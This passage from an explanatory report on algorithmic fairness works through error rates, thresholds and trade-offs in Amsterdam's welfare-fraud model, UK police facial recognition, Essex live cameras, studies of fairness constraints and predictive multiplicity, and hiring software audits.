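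Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants overall, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men. The standard error of that three-point gap is about 1.8 points, so chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten even if the model treated men and women alike.

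The best way to find the cause of the reversal would be to run both versions of the model on the pilot's applications and compare their errors. The city gave Lighthouse totals for both versions and for the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, but Lighthouse does not attribute the reversal to a cause in its written analysis. The effects of reweighting before the pilot are clearer because Lighthouse compared the model with and without it. Reweighting made the shares of wrong flags nearly equal, but it widened the precision gap and worsened the result for parents.

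### Recall against a disputed label

All recall figures here are based on the cases that city staff judged worth investigating. Bargh and colleagues note that error rates are only as reliable as such records, and Amsterdam's labels have two weaknesses. Nobody labelled the people whom caseworkers never investigated, so the data omit errors that no one suspected. Lighthouse also points out that caseworkers may have been quicker to judge non-Dutch people's applications worth investigating.

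The second kind of bias would distort the measures by different amounts. Suppose caseworkers gave the label to one in five blameless non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random. The blameless people who kept the correct label would still be a random sample of all blameless people, so the measured false-positive rate of 44% would be right. The other figures would not:

| Original model, non-Dutch applicants | As measured | If one in five blameless people had the wrong label |
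|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 59.7% | 49.6% |
| Recall | 59.2% | 62.3% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, share of whole group | 17.7% | 22.1% |

The base rate for non-Dutch applicants would be close to the Dutch figure of 47.0%, and precision would be slightly below the Dutch 60.4%. Non-Dutch applicants would have been 61% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, rather than 29%, so the city's measure would have understated the burden on them. If caseworkers had made their mistakes mainly about people whose features also raised their risk scores in the model, the measured false-positive rate would be too low as well.

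When labels are biased, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2020) studied training data biased against one group, for instance because some of its true cases were recorded as non-cases or left out. Ordinary training on such data can produce a model that is less accurate about the real outcomes, but they proved that requiring equal recall during training recovers the most accurate model under several kinds of bias.

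Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 people with a risky profile, 70% of whom are true cases, and 600 with a safe profile, 10% of whom are. The best model flags everyone with the risky profile in both groups and is 82% accurate. If group B's records miss a random 40% of its true cases, only 42% of its people with the risky profile appear to be true cases, so a group-aware model trained for accuracy flags nobody in B. Its real accuracy in B falls to 66% and its real recall to zero.

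Requiring equal recall can repair this, because the recorded cases in B are a random sample of the real ones. Flagging the risky profile finds 82% of the recorded cases in each group. The software can satisfy the rule by flagging that profile in both groups or by flagging nobody. On the biased records, flagging the profile makes 448 mistakes and flagging nobody makes 544, so the software flags the profile in both groups, and real accuracy in B returns to 82%.

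This works only if the most accurate model on the true outcomes satisfies the rule, since otherwise no constrained model could match it. In the example it does, because both groups have the same profiles and base rates. The bias must also not dominate the data. If B had more than two and a half times as many members as A, flagging nobody would produce fewer recorded mistakes, and the software would equalise recall by no longer flagging the true cases in A either.

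Lighthouse suspects the opposite bias in Amsterdam, with blameless people recorded as cases. By the same reasoning, the rule to impose would be an equal false-positive rate, which such mistakes do not change if they are random. The city used a related measure that, unlike the false-positive rate, depends on the disputed base rates. If the labels exaggerated the errors of non-Dutch applicants, some of the apparent loss of recall from reweighting was not real, and the reweighted model may have been more accurate than the records showed. Otherwise, reweighting caused the city to miss real cases. The arrest records used to judge pretrial detention are uncertain in the same way.

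Amsterdam could have reduced this uncertainty by having staff who did not know applicants' nationality check a random sample of applications, regardless of score. Its pre-pilot checks had no consequences for applicants, so it could have done this without anyone losing benefits. It would still have been slow, because at a base rate of 7%, checking 1,000 applications would find only about 70 true cases. If half of them were non-Dutch, the standard error on recall for each group would be about eight points, more than the loss that reweighting would probably have caused.

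## UK police facial recognition: one higher threshold for everyone

Amsterdam tried to spread wrong flags evenly by reweighting its training data. In autumn 2024 Britain's police chiefs took the simpler step of raising the threshold for everybody on the facial recognition system that all forces share. This cut false matches in every group and so narrowed the gaps between groups. A month later they restored the old threshold because forces complained that the system was producing far fewer leads.

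### What a search returns

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people police have detained. Officers can search these for an unknown suspect using a picture from, for example, CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Software from Cognitec scores how closely each stored face resembles the one in the picture and returns the best matches above a threshold. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator compares the faces by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Police are supposed to treat the result as intelligence and look for other evidence.

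Each case is a search, and a true case is a search for somebody whose image is in the database. The true-positive identification rate, which is recall, is the share of those searches that return the right person. The false-positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return somebody.

A false match harms a stranger whose custody image the search returned and whom police may now investigate. The stranger is usually of the same ethnic group and sex as the suspect. A missed match benefits the suspect and harms the victims of the crime, or of a later crime by the same person.

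### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the version of the software that the police use. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images, split equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the collection and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph had been left out.

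With no threshold, the system ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns a list of other people whenever the person is not in the database. The table shows the effect of adding a threshold, with accuracy calculated from the laboratory's rates and its mix of searches.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 82.7% |
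| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 92.9% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 98.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 96.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers recall by 7.1 percentage points and accuracy by 1.9. In every 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, the software misses 81 instead of 10.

The fall in accuracy depends on the mix of searches in the laboratory test, where 47% had a true match. Nobody has published the share in real police work. If it were 28%, accuracy would be 97.8% at both thresholds, despite the extra missed suspects. If it were 10%, accuracy would rise from 97.5% to 99.2% at the higher threshold, while recall would still fall by 7.1 points.

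Most of the benefit of raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 is reached by 0.85. Raising it to 0.85 avoids 25 false matches per 1,000 searches without a true match, but misses 16 more people per 1,000 searches with one. Raising it further to 0.9 avoids only two more false matches and misses another 55 people.

### What each group gains and loses

The laboratory also reported the rates by ethnicity, sex and age. The groups refer to the person in the search picture.

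| | False positives at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 | Recall at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

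At a threshold of 0.8, recall is almost the same for every group, but false-positive rates differ widely. At 0.9, the false-positive rates are all zero, but recall differs by 11 points between Asian and Black subjects, and the recall differences between all three ethnic groups are statistically significant. If each group has the same mix of searches, accuracy is 2.7 points lower for Black subjects than for white ones at 0.8 and 2.1 points lower at 0.9. The gap at 0.8 comes almost entirely from false matches, while the gap at 0.9 comes entirely from missed matches.

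The higher threshold reduced recall by 16 points for Black men and 9 points for Black women, even though Black women had by far the highest false-positive rate, at 0.8, and Black men had almost no false positives. A single threshold has to be high enough for the group with the highest false-positive rate, so recall falls for every other group too. Setting separate thresholds by group, as in the worked example of two groups of 1,000, would require an operator to judge a stranger's ethnicity and sex from a photograph.

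Raising a single threshold lowers every group's false-positive rate, whereas the equality rules in earlier sections make the better-off group's rate worse. The gap between groups closes because no rate can fall below zero. A higher threshold therefore works more like the ceiling on harm that Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed.

Raising the threshold can increase the ratio between groups' false-positive rates before the gap closes, even as the difference in percentage points shrinks. The rate for Black subjects was 4.4 times the rate for white subjects at a threshold of 0.7, 10 times at 0.75 and well over 100 times at 0.8, while the difference fell from 39 points to 5.5. The widely repeated figure that the system makes almost 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white women comes from the 0.8 threshold, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. Results at that threshold are a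 weak basis for an exact ratio, because the 0.04% rate for white subjects represents about one of roughly 1,600 searches, but the gap itself is not in doubt.

### A month at the higher threshold

The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), that the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. Police chiefs had learned of it in September. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces objected, and the council reversed the order the following month. Neither the council nor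 the Home Office would say what threshold the police now use.

The Home Office's summary suggests that the police use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. It puts recall "at the operational setting" at over 99%, and recall in the laboratory's test reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. If the police use 0.75, the relevant false-positive rates from the test are 38.5% for Black women and 1.6% for white men.

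The fall from 56% to 14% looks like a collapse in recall, but it is not a measure of recall. A possible match may be the right person or a stranger, and the documents do not separate them. Suppose forces ran 1,000 searches at each threshold. Both columns below fit the published figures:

| | Most lost matches were false | Most lost matches were true |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a possible match, old threshold | 560 | 560 |
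| of which included the right person | 150 | 500 |
| Searches with a possible match, higher threshold | 140 | 140 |
| of which included the right person | 140 | 140 |
| Fall in the number of right people found | 7% | 72% |

In the first column the police lost almost nothing except false leads. In the second they lost most of what made the system useful.

The laboratory's results are not enough to decide between the two, because its photographs were much better than the ones police usually have. The volunteers' faces were in focus and large, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most of them faced the camera. On those images, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would have cut the share of searches returning a candidate only from about 48% to 43%. A blurred CCTV image scores lower against the right person's custody image, so a higher threshold would lose more true matches than it did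 in the test. Custody images can be poor too. A review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate, cited in Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, found that a sizeable portion of those taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition.

The size of the database, however, suggests that a higher threshold would also remove many false matches. In a later test of other software, the laboratory assumed that a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false matches, as long as the rate is low. The national database is about 100 times the size of the test collection. At 0.8, a search for an Asian or Black person who is not in the database could well return a stranger more than half the time. The higher threshold probably removed both correct and false matches. The police could have separated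 the two effects by rerunning old searches in which investigators had since confirmed who the suspect was, and counting how many of those people the higher threshold still found.

### The case for going back, and against

The forces argued that the higher threshold made the system nearly useless. In its documents, the council accepts that the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but records a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The council's lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the council had reverted to the lower threshold "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm". The argument has some force, because a missed match in a rape case can leave the attacker free, while an operator can dismiss a false match in a minute if the faces plainly differ. Anyone who weighs the two errors that way should prefer a low threshold, for the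 same reason a screening service should.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that incorrect matches also waste police time. The campaign group Liberty (2025) objected that forces kept using a system they knew to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities. The critics' strongest point is that a low threshold benefits the whole public, but the false matches fall mostly on Asian people, Black women and people under about 40 whose only connection to the case is a past custody photograph.

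The secrecy made the trade-off harder to judge. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it was disappointing that nobody had informed the regulator sooner.

The Home Office relies on the human checks and on a replacement for the software. It also points out that it did not choose the threshold. In a March 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), Jones explained that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against "the operational imperative to find true matches".

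The main question is therefore how much protection the human checks give, which the laboratory did not test. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the council's documents, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and it published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks, and that police did not always log their searches. Both findings weaken the case for the low threshold, which assumes that someone checks every result carefully.

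CaraComp also cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 retrospective searches by UK police in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% in 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same systems, and neither measures recall. On 4 November the government announced a new independent watchdog for police use of the technology, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

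### Software that needs no compromise, on good photographs

The National Physical Laboratory ran the same searches with the replacement algorithm, from the company Idemia, and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia's scores use a different scale. The right person always scored at least 3,981, and no stranger scored more than 3,051. Any threshold between those figures gives every group 100% recall and no false matches, so the police would not have to accept lower recall to avoid false matches.

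Outside that range the gaps come back. At a threshold low enough to give false matches in 5% of searches, the false match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, although the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a threshold high enough to lower recall to 95%, recall was 97.4% for Asian, 95.2% for white and 92.5% for Black subjects. Some groups are still harder for the software to match, but within the range it separates correct matches from false ones so well on these photographs that the difference doesn't matter.

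Whether this holds in use again depends on database size and photo quality. The larger database is probably manageable. In the test, the false-positive rate halved with roughly every 145-point increase in the threshold. If that pattern continues, a threshold of about 3,300 would keep false matches to around 1% of searches even with 19 million images, and that threshold is still below the lowest score of any correct match. Bad photographs are the bigger risk, because they lower the scores of correct matches and the test included none.

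The Home Office has committed £26 million to the new national system, but as of March 2026 police had not yet tested it in operation. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results, officials will base the recommended settings partly on the laboratory's evidence, and police can change them later. The forces that asked for the old threshold in 2024 could therefore ask for a lower one again if they lose leads because of poor images. A newer version of the existing software might also have helped. The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, although 5.9 is current, and Cognitec said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

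### Live cameras in Essex

Thirteen forces also use live facial recognition, in which street cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alert officers to a match. A false alert harms the passer-by, because an officer may stop them. Almost nobody who walks past is on the list, so accuracy is even less informative than for database searches.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers the software Essex Police use. The laboratory ran it on video of the same 401 volunteers, who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff nearly 4,000 times in 2022. It searched against 180,000 images, then scaled down the number of false alerts to estimate how many there would be with smaller, more realistic watchlists.

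| Threshold | Recall | False alerts, watchlist of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 people |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that Essex has used a threshold of 55 since August 2024. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and ten of them are on the watchlist of 18,000. At that threshold, the system finds about nine of the ten and raises about 18 false alerts, which makes it 99.98% accurate. A system that was switched off would be 99.99% accurate, because its only errors would be the ten people it missed.

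Biometric Update treats Essex's setting of 55 as laxer than the 0.64 that police in London and South Wales use. That comparison is unreliable because those forces use different software from Essex, and the laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms are not comparable.

At 55 the laboratory considers the system equitable, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference between groups. But there were only seven false alerts at that threshold, from three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman), which is probably too few to show a difference. At 50 there were 21, and the difference by ethnicity and sex was significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the false alert rate for Black women at 50 was 1 in 375, worse than the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. With a watchlist of 1,800 the same setting passes, because every group's rate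 is ten times lower, though the ratio between groups is unchanged. The laboratory is in effect applying a ceiling on each group's rate, as the police chiefs did.

Essex also commissioned a field trial from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past working police cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. In the example of 100,000 passers-by, that difference would lower accuracy by about 0.004 points.

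The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants on the watchlist than others, and men than women. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants. If false alerts were equally likely for everyone, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Essex Police paused the cameras, and the decision became public in March 2026 through the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

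Higher recall for Black people means that a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. In the laboratory's figures, recall was three or four points higher for Black volunteers than for white ones at every threshold from 45 to 63. Moving one threshold up or down therefore changes how many people of each group the cameras find but leaves the difference about the same. This gives little support to the view, which Wilding and Booth attribute to experts, that a change of settings could correct the difference. Some of it may come from the conditions on the day, since recall ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments and more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest rate. Essex Police worked with the supplier on a software update, revised their procedures, and said they were confident enough to start using the cameras again.

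## Five benchmark datasets: similar scores, different people

A developer who adds a fairness constraint usually has several methods to choose from, and picks among them by accuracy and the remaining gap between groups. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) found that methods with similar scores on those two measures mostly don't change decisions about the same people.

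They trained a neural network for accuracy alone on each of five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, a bank's customers (some of whom took out a term deposit) and credit card customers who might default. They then applied five methods that aim for equal selection rates and three that aim for equal error rates, tuning them where possible to similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. For each method, they listed the people whose outcome differed from the original network's.

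Overlap here is the number of people whose decision every method changed, divided by the number whose decision at least one method changed. It was below 9% on every dataset for both kinds of rule, and below 2% for equal selection rates on the credit card data.

This measure is strict because a single method that changes few decisions lowers the overlap for all of them. The overlap can't exceed the smallest number of decisions changed by any method divided by the largest. The next table shows that ceiling, calculated from the average share of decisions that each method for equal selection rates changed.

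| Dataset | Fewest decisions changed | Most decisions changed | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.6% | 18.9% | 45% |
| Bank | 1.7% | 9.4% | 18% |
| COMPAS | 13.6% | 31.1% | 44% |
| Credit card | 0.4% | 18.4% | 2% |
| Dutch census | 18.2% | 47.7% | 38% |

The sizes alone explain the tiny overlap on the credit card data but not the overlap on the other four datasets, so there the methods really did pick different people.

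The 47.7% may be a mistake. In their discussion, Krco and colleagues give 31%, on COMPAS, as the most that any method changed. Their selection rates for the Dutch census also show that the method lowered men's rate by 35 points and left women's unchanged, which takes far fewer changes than 47.7% would imply. The scores also differed more than intended. On Adult, one method was 77.0% accurate, while the other three with published accuracy were between 81.7% and 83.2%.

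### Five questions about two models

Krco and colleagues propose five questions to ask about any constrained model: how many decisions changed, in which direction, what happened to the selection rate, who was affected, and which groups the constraint left out. To show why these questions are needed, they describe two models with the same accuracy and the same gap, one of which accepts one-third of applicants and the other two-thirds.

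To see how this can happen, suppose 300 men and 300 women apply for a loan, and the features divide each sex into three tiers of 100.

| Would repay, of 100 | Strong | Borderline | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Women | 90 | 40 | 10 |

The original model approves everyone with a better than even chance of repaying, which means both strong tiers and the borderline men. It is 80% accurate and approves 80% of the people who would repay. Model 1 equalises selection rates by refusing the borderline men, and model 2 does so by approving the borderline women. Suppose also that 100 applicants of each sex are under 30, that none of them is borderline, and that all three models approve 30 of the young men and 10 of the young women.

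| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Gap in selection rates | 0 | 0 |
| How many decisions changed? | 100 | 100 |
| In which direction? | All lose a loan | All gain a loan |
| Selection rate | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Who was affected? | Men aged 30 or over | Women aged 30 or over |
| Who was left out? | Women under 30 | Women under 30 |
| Recall | 60% | 93% |
| Precision | 90% | 70% |

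No applicant is in both sets of changed decisions. Model 1 refuses 60 men who would have repaid, and model 2 lends to 60 women who will default. Among applicants under 30, men are still three times as likely as women to get a loan under either model.

The selection rate is the most useful of the five answers for judging recall. Rearranging the definitions gives

recall = (selection rate + base rate − share of decisions that are wrong) ÷ (2 × base rate)

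If two models are equally accurate on the same people, their recall differs by the difference in their selection rates divided by twice the base rate. Here the recall gap is 33 points. At a base rate of 5%, a one-point difference in selection rate would mean a ten-point difference in recall.

### The answers on Adult

Krco and colleagues published selection rates for three of the methods that equalise them. One rewrites the training data so that it reveals less about a person's sex. Another, adversarial training, penalises the model when a second network can guess the person's sex. The third changes decisions the original model was unsure about. The values in the recall column come from the formula above, using Adult's base rate of 23.9%.

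| Adult | Accuracy | Selected, men | Selected, women | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 84.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% | about 63% |
| Rewritten training data | 81.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% | about 48% |
| Adversarial training | 83.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% | about 45% |
| Unsure decisions changed | 82.3% | 9.3% | 8.8% | about 32% |

The first and last of the three constrained models differ by 0.6 points in accuracy and about 16 points in recall. A developer comparing only accuracy and the gaps between groups would have little reason to prefer either, and might pick the one that misses two-thirds of the high earners. The recall figures could be off by a few points, because the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. For example, the third method reduced the number of people selected by about 12% of everyone in the data, yet changed only 11.2% of decisions.

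It closed the gap entirely by selecting fewer men. Other methods made some changes that didn't help close the gap, by selecting more men or fewer women. These made up more than 15% of the changes for the method that rewrites the data, and more than 37% for the exponentiated gradient method in the Fairlearn toolkit. Some may be side effects of keeping the rest of the model accurate.

Krco and colleagues looked for features that separate the people whose decisions one method changed from those whose decisions another changed. Among women, marital status and education separated the people affected by rewriting the data from those affected by adversarial training. Among men, country of origin and capital gains separated the people affected by rewriting the data from those affected by changing decisions the model was unsure about. But when they retrained the models and repeated the analysis, they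 found different features, so these patterns are of little use for predicting whom a method will affect next time.

The people left out were mostly young. Among people younger than about 26, almost every method selected one sex at less than half the rate of the other, although the two sexes' overall rates were close to equal. Averages over broader groups can hide similar differences. When Chen and colleagues defined groups by two traits at once, the methods generally lowered recall and selection rates for the most privileged group and raised them for the two least privileged. The group in between gained about as often as it lost.

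### Ten runs of the same method

Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. On Adult, the exponentiated gradient method changed 18.9% of decisions on average, but only 0.06% of decisions changed in every run, so almost nobody affected in one run was affected in all ten.

Much of this may come from how the method makes predictions. According to Fairlearn's documentation, it draws one model at random from a weighted mixture for each person, so repeating the prediction for the same person can give a different result. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide explains that the randomness is deliberate, because many fairness definitions can't be met without it.

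Suppose the ten runs produced exactly the same weighted models, and 37.8% of people had a 50% chance of a changed decision while everyone else had none. The average run would change 18.9% of decisions. Each person in that 37.8% would have a 0.5<sup>10</sup> chance, or about 0.1%, of a changed decision in all ten runs, so this would happen to about 0.04% of everyone. That is close to the published 0.06%, so the random draws could account for nearly all of the instability.

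The published figures don't prove that they do. On COMPAS, the same method changed 31.1% of decisions on average and the same 29.7% in every run when it equalised selection rates, which suggests that one model nearly always decided. When it equalised error rates, the figures were 29.9% and 0.07%. Other methods are unstable without such draws. Adversarial training changed 11.6% of Adult decisions on average, but only 4.2% in every run. Among the methods that do not simply repeat a fixed rule, separate thresholds for each group were the most stable, at 8.6% and 8.5%.

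A developer could separate the two causes by using the weights to calculate each person's chance of selection in every run. If the chances barely move between runs, the random draws explain the instability. Fixing the random seed makes the answers repeatable, but it doesn't give the refused person a better reason for the refusal.

### What accuracy and equality leave open

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement about individuals among models that perform equally well. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023), Long, Hsu and colleagues showed that a fairness constraint need not reduce this disagreement, even though it rules some models out.

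The formal result concerns a set of models that each make errors on at most a share ε of people, where ε is no more than one half. If the set has more than 1/ε models, there is a dataset on which every model perfectly satisfies a group fairness rule, either equal selection rates or equal accuracy in each group, yet every person gets conflicting decisions from the set.

A set of models can be equally accurate across groups and still give everyone conflicting decisions. Suppose ten models are each wrong about a different tenth of every group. Each model is 90% accurate in every group, but for each person one model disagrees with the other nine. An earlier version, *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, gives the share of people with conflicting decisions as m × ε, up to 100%, for m models with error rate ε. So two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about 20%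 of people.

The proof allows any classifier, including absurd ones, whereas a real training method produces a much narrower range. For equal accuracy, the proof also requires that two people with identical features have the same true outcome, and that the group sizes share a large common divisor, which must be at least 100 with 11 models and 10% error. The result shows that accuracy and group equality alone can't keep arbitrariness low, but not that a constraint raises it, because the same construction works for unconstrained models.

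Long and colleagues give an example with one feature, two groups and a single threshold. Without a constraint, the best threshold is zero. The gap in error rates between the groups, averaged over recall and the false-positive rate, is then 0.15. A limit of 0.10 rules that threshold out, and two others, one on each side of zero, tie for the lowest error. The same happened with the 600 loan applicants, where the constraint replaced a single most accurate model with two that tie. Exact ties depend on convenient numbers, but a developer who measures accuracy on a few thousand people can't tell a tie from a small difference.

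Long and colleagues also measured the effect on real data by training ten models with different random seeds to predict Brazilian students' exam results, then applying fairness methods. The average gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, the scores varied less between seeds for half the students and much more for the other half. A third method produced models that gave the same prediction for 90% of students, so fairness methods don't always increase this variation. On an American dataset about school performance, the constrained models' predictions for 20% of students were comparable to a coin flip. Looser and stricter constraints produced similar amounts of this arbitrariness.

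Their remedy is to average the scores of many retrained models. With 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data, the averaged scores varied no more than the unconstrained models' scores. The gaps between groups stayed small, although this isn't guaranteed.

### Disagreement close to the threshold

Some disagreement is unavoidable, and it doesn't show that a model is unfair. Suppose retraining shifts a person's score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Someone with a true score of 0.5 will be above the 0.5 threshold half the time, and someone at 0.6 about 98% of the time. For the first person, the features don't favour either outcome, so neither prediction is worse. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats disagreement as inherent in training imperfect models,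 not as a failure by the company that provides one.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that arbitrariness can be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, and that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap.

Krco and colleagues' data partly support this reply. Most methods changed decisions about which the original network was least confident. For every changed decision, exactly one of the original and new answers is right, so dividing the loss of accuracy by the share of changed decisions gives how much more often the original answers were right. On Adult, adversarial training changed 11.6% of decisions and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so the original decision was right for about 56% of the people affected, which is close to even. For the exponentiated gradient method, it was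 right for about 70%. Many of those people were not borderline, so the defence doesn't cover them.

It also does not cover the selection rate. A lender may be unable to say which of two borderline applicants deserves a loan, but it can deliberately choose whether to lend to one-third or two-thirds of applicants, and explain that choice. Borderline cases can also follow a stated rule. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* suggests resolving ambiguity in favour of the person being assessed. For a risk score, that would mean treating people as low risk when good models disagree about them.

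### Four million job applications

An arbitrary refusal matters less to someone who can apply elsewhere, unless the same company's software also screens the next application. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model for the position scores the results and recommends everyone above 0.5.

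The results pass the four-fifths rule when pooled across all positions, because the lowest recommendation rate is 90% of the highest. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was statistically significant.

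| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that fail the rule | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected one there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures correct for the failures that occur by chance when hundreds of positions are tested. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions fail for Black applicants. Press reports have confused applications with applicants in the second row. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) gives 26% as the share of Black applicants, but it is the share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.7%.

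Bana explained to Dunham how a tool's average can look balanced when it favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose the tool recommends 70% of Black and 50% of white applicants for a warehouse job, and 35% and 55% for a finance job, with equal numbers applying for each. Overall, it recommends 52.5% of each group, but for the finance job it recommends Black applicants at only 64% of the rate for white applicants.

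The vendor tries to remove bias from every model it builds, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected had been trained with constraints against adverse impact. Evidently, a constraint can hold on the training data and still fail among the people who apply. Bommasani and colleagues could not calculate recall or count the good candidates the models rejected, because they had no measure of how well any applicant would have done the job. Their results also don't show that any employer broke the law, and they cover only one vendor. Most applicants did not report their race.

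The study also tracked individuals across applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from the models, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before their chance of being rejected everywhere fell below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its official example appears to combine all positions and employers in one calculation. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately.

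### What a report would have to include

Readers can't see any of this from accuracy and gaps alone. The easiest addition is each group's selection rate and base rate, before and after the constraint. Together with the group's accuracy, these determine its recall and precision. Publishing each group's four confusion-matrix counts would save readers the arithmetic and show how small the samples are.

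A report also needs to count the changed decisions by group and direction, and the true cases among them, so that readers can see how the models differ. Among the 600 loan applicants, model 1 would cause 100 men to lose a loan, 60 of whom would have repaid, and nobody to gain one. Model 2 would cause 100 women to gain a loan, 40 of whom would repay, and nobody to lose one.

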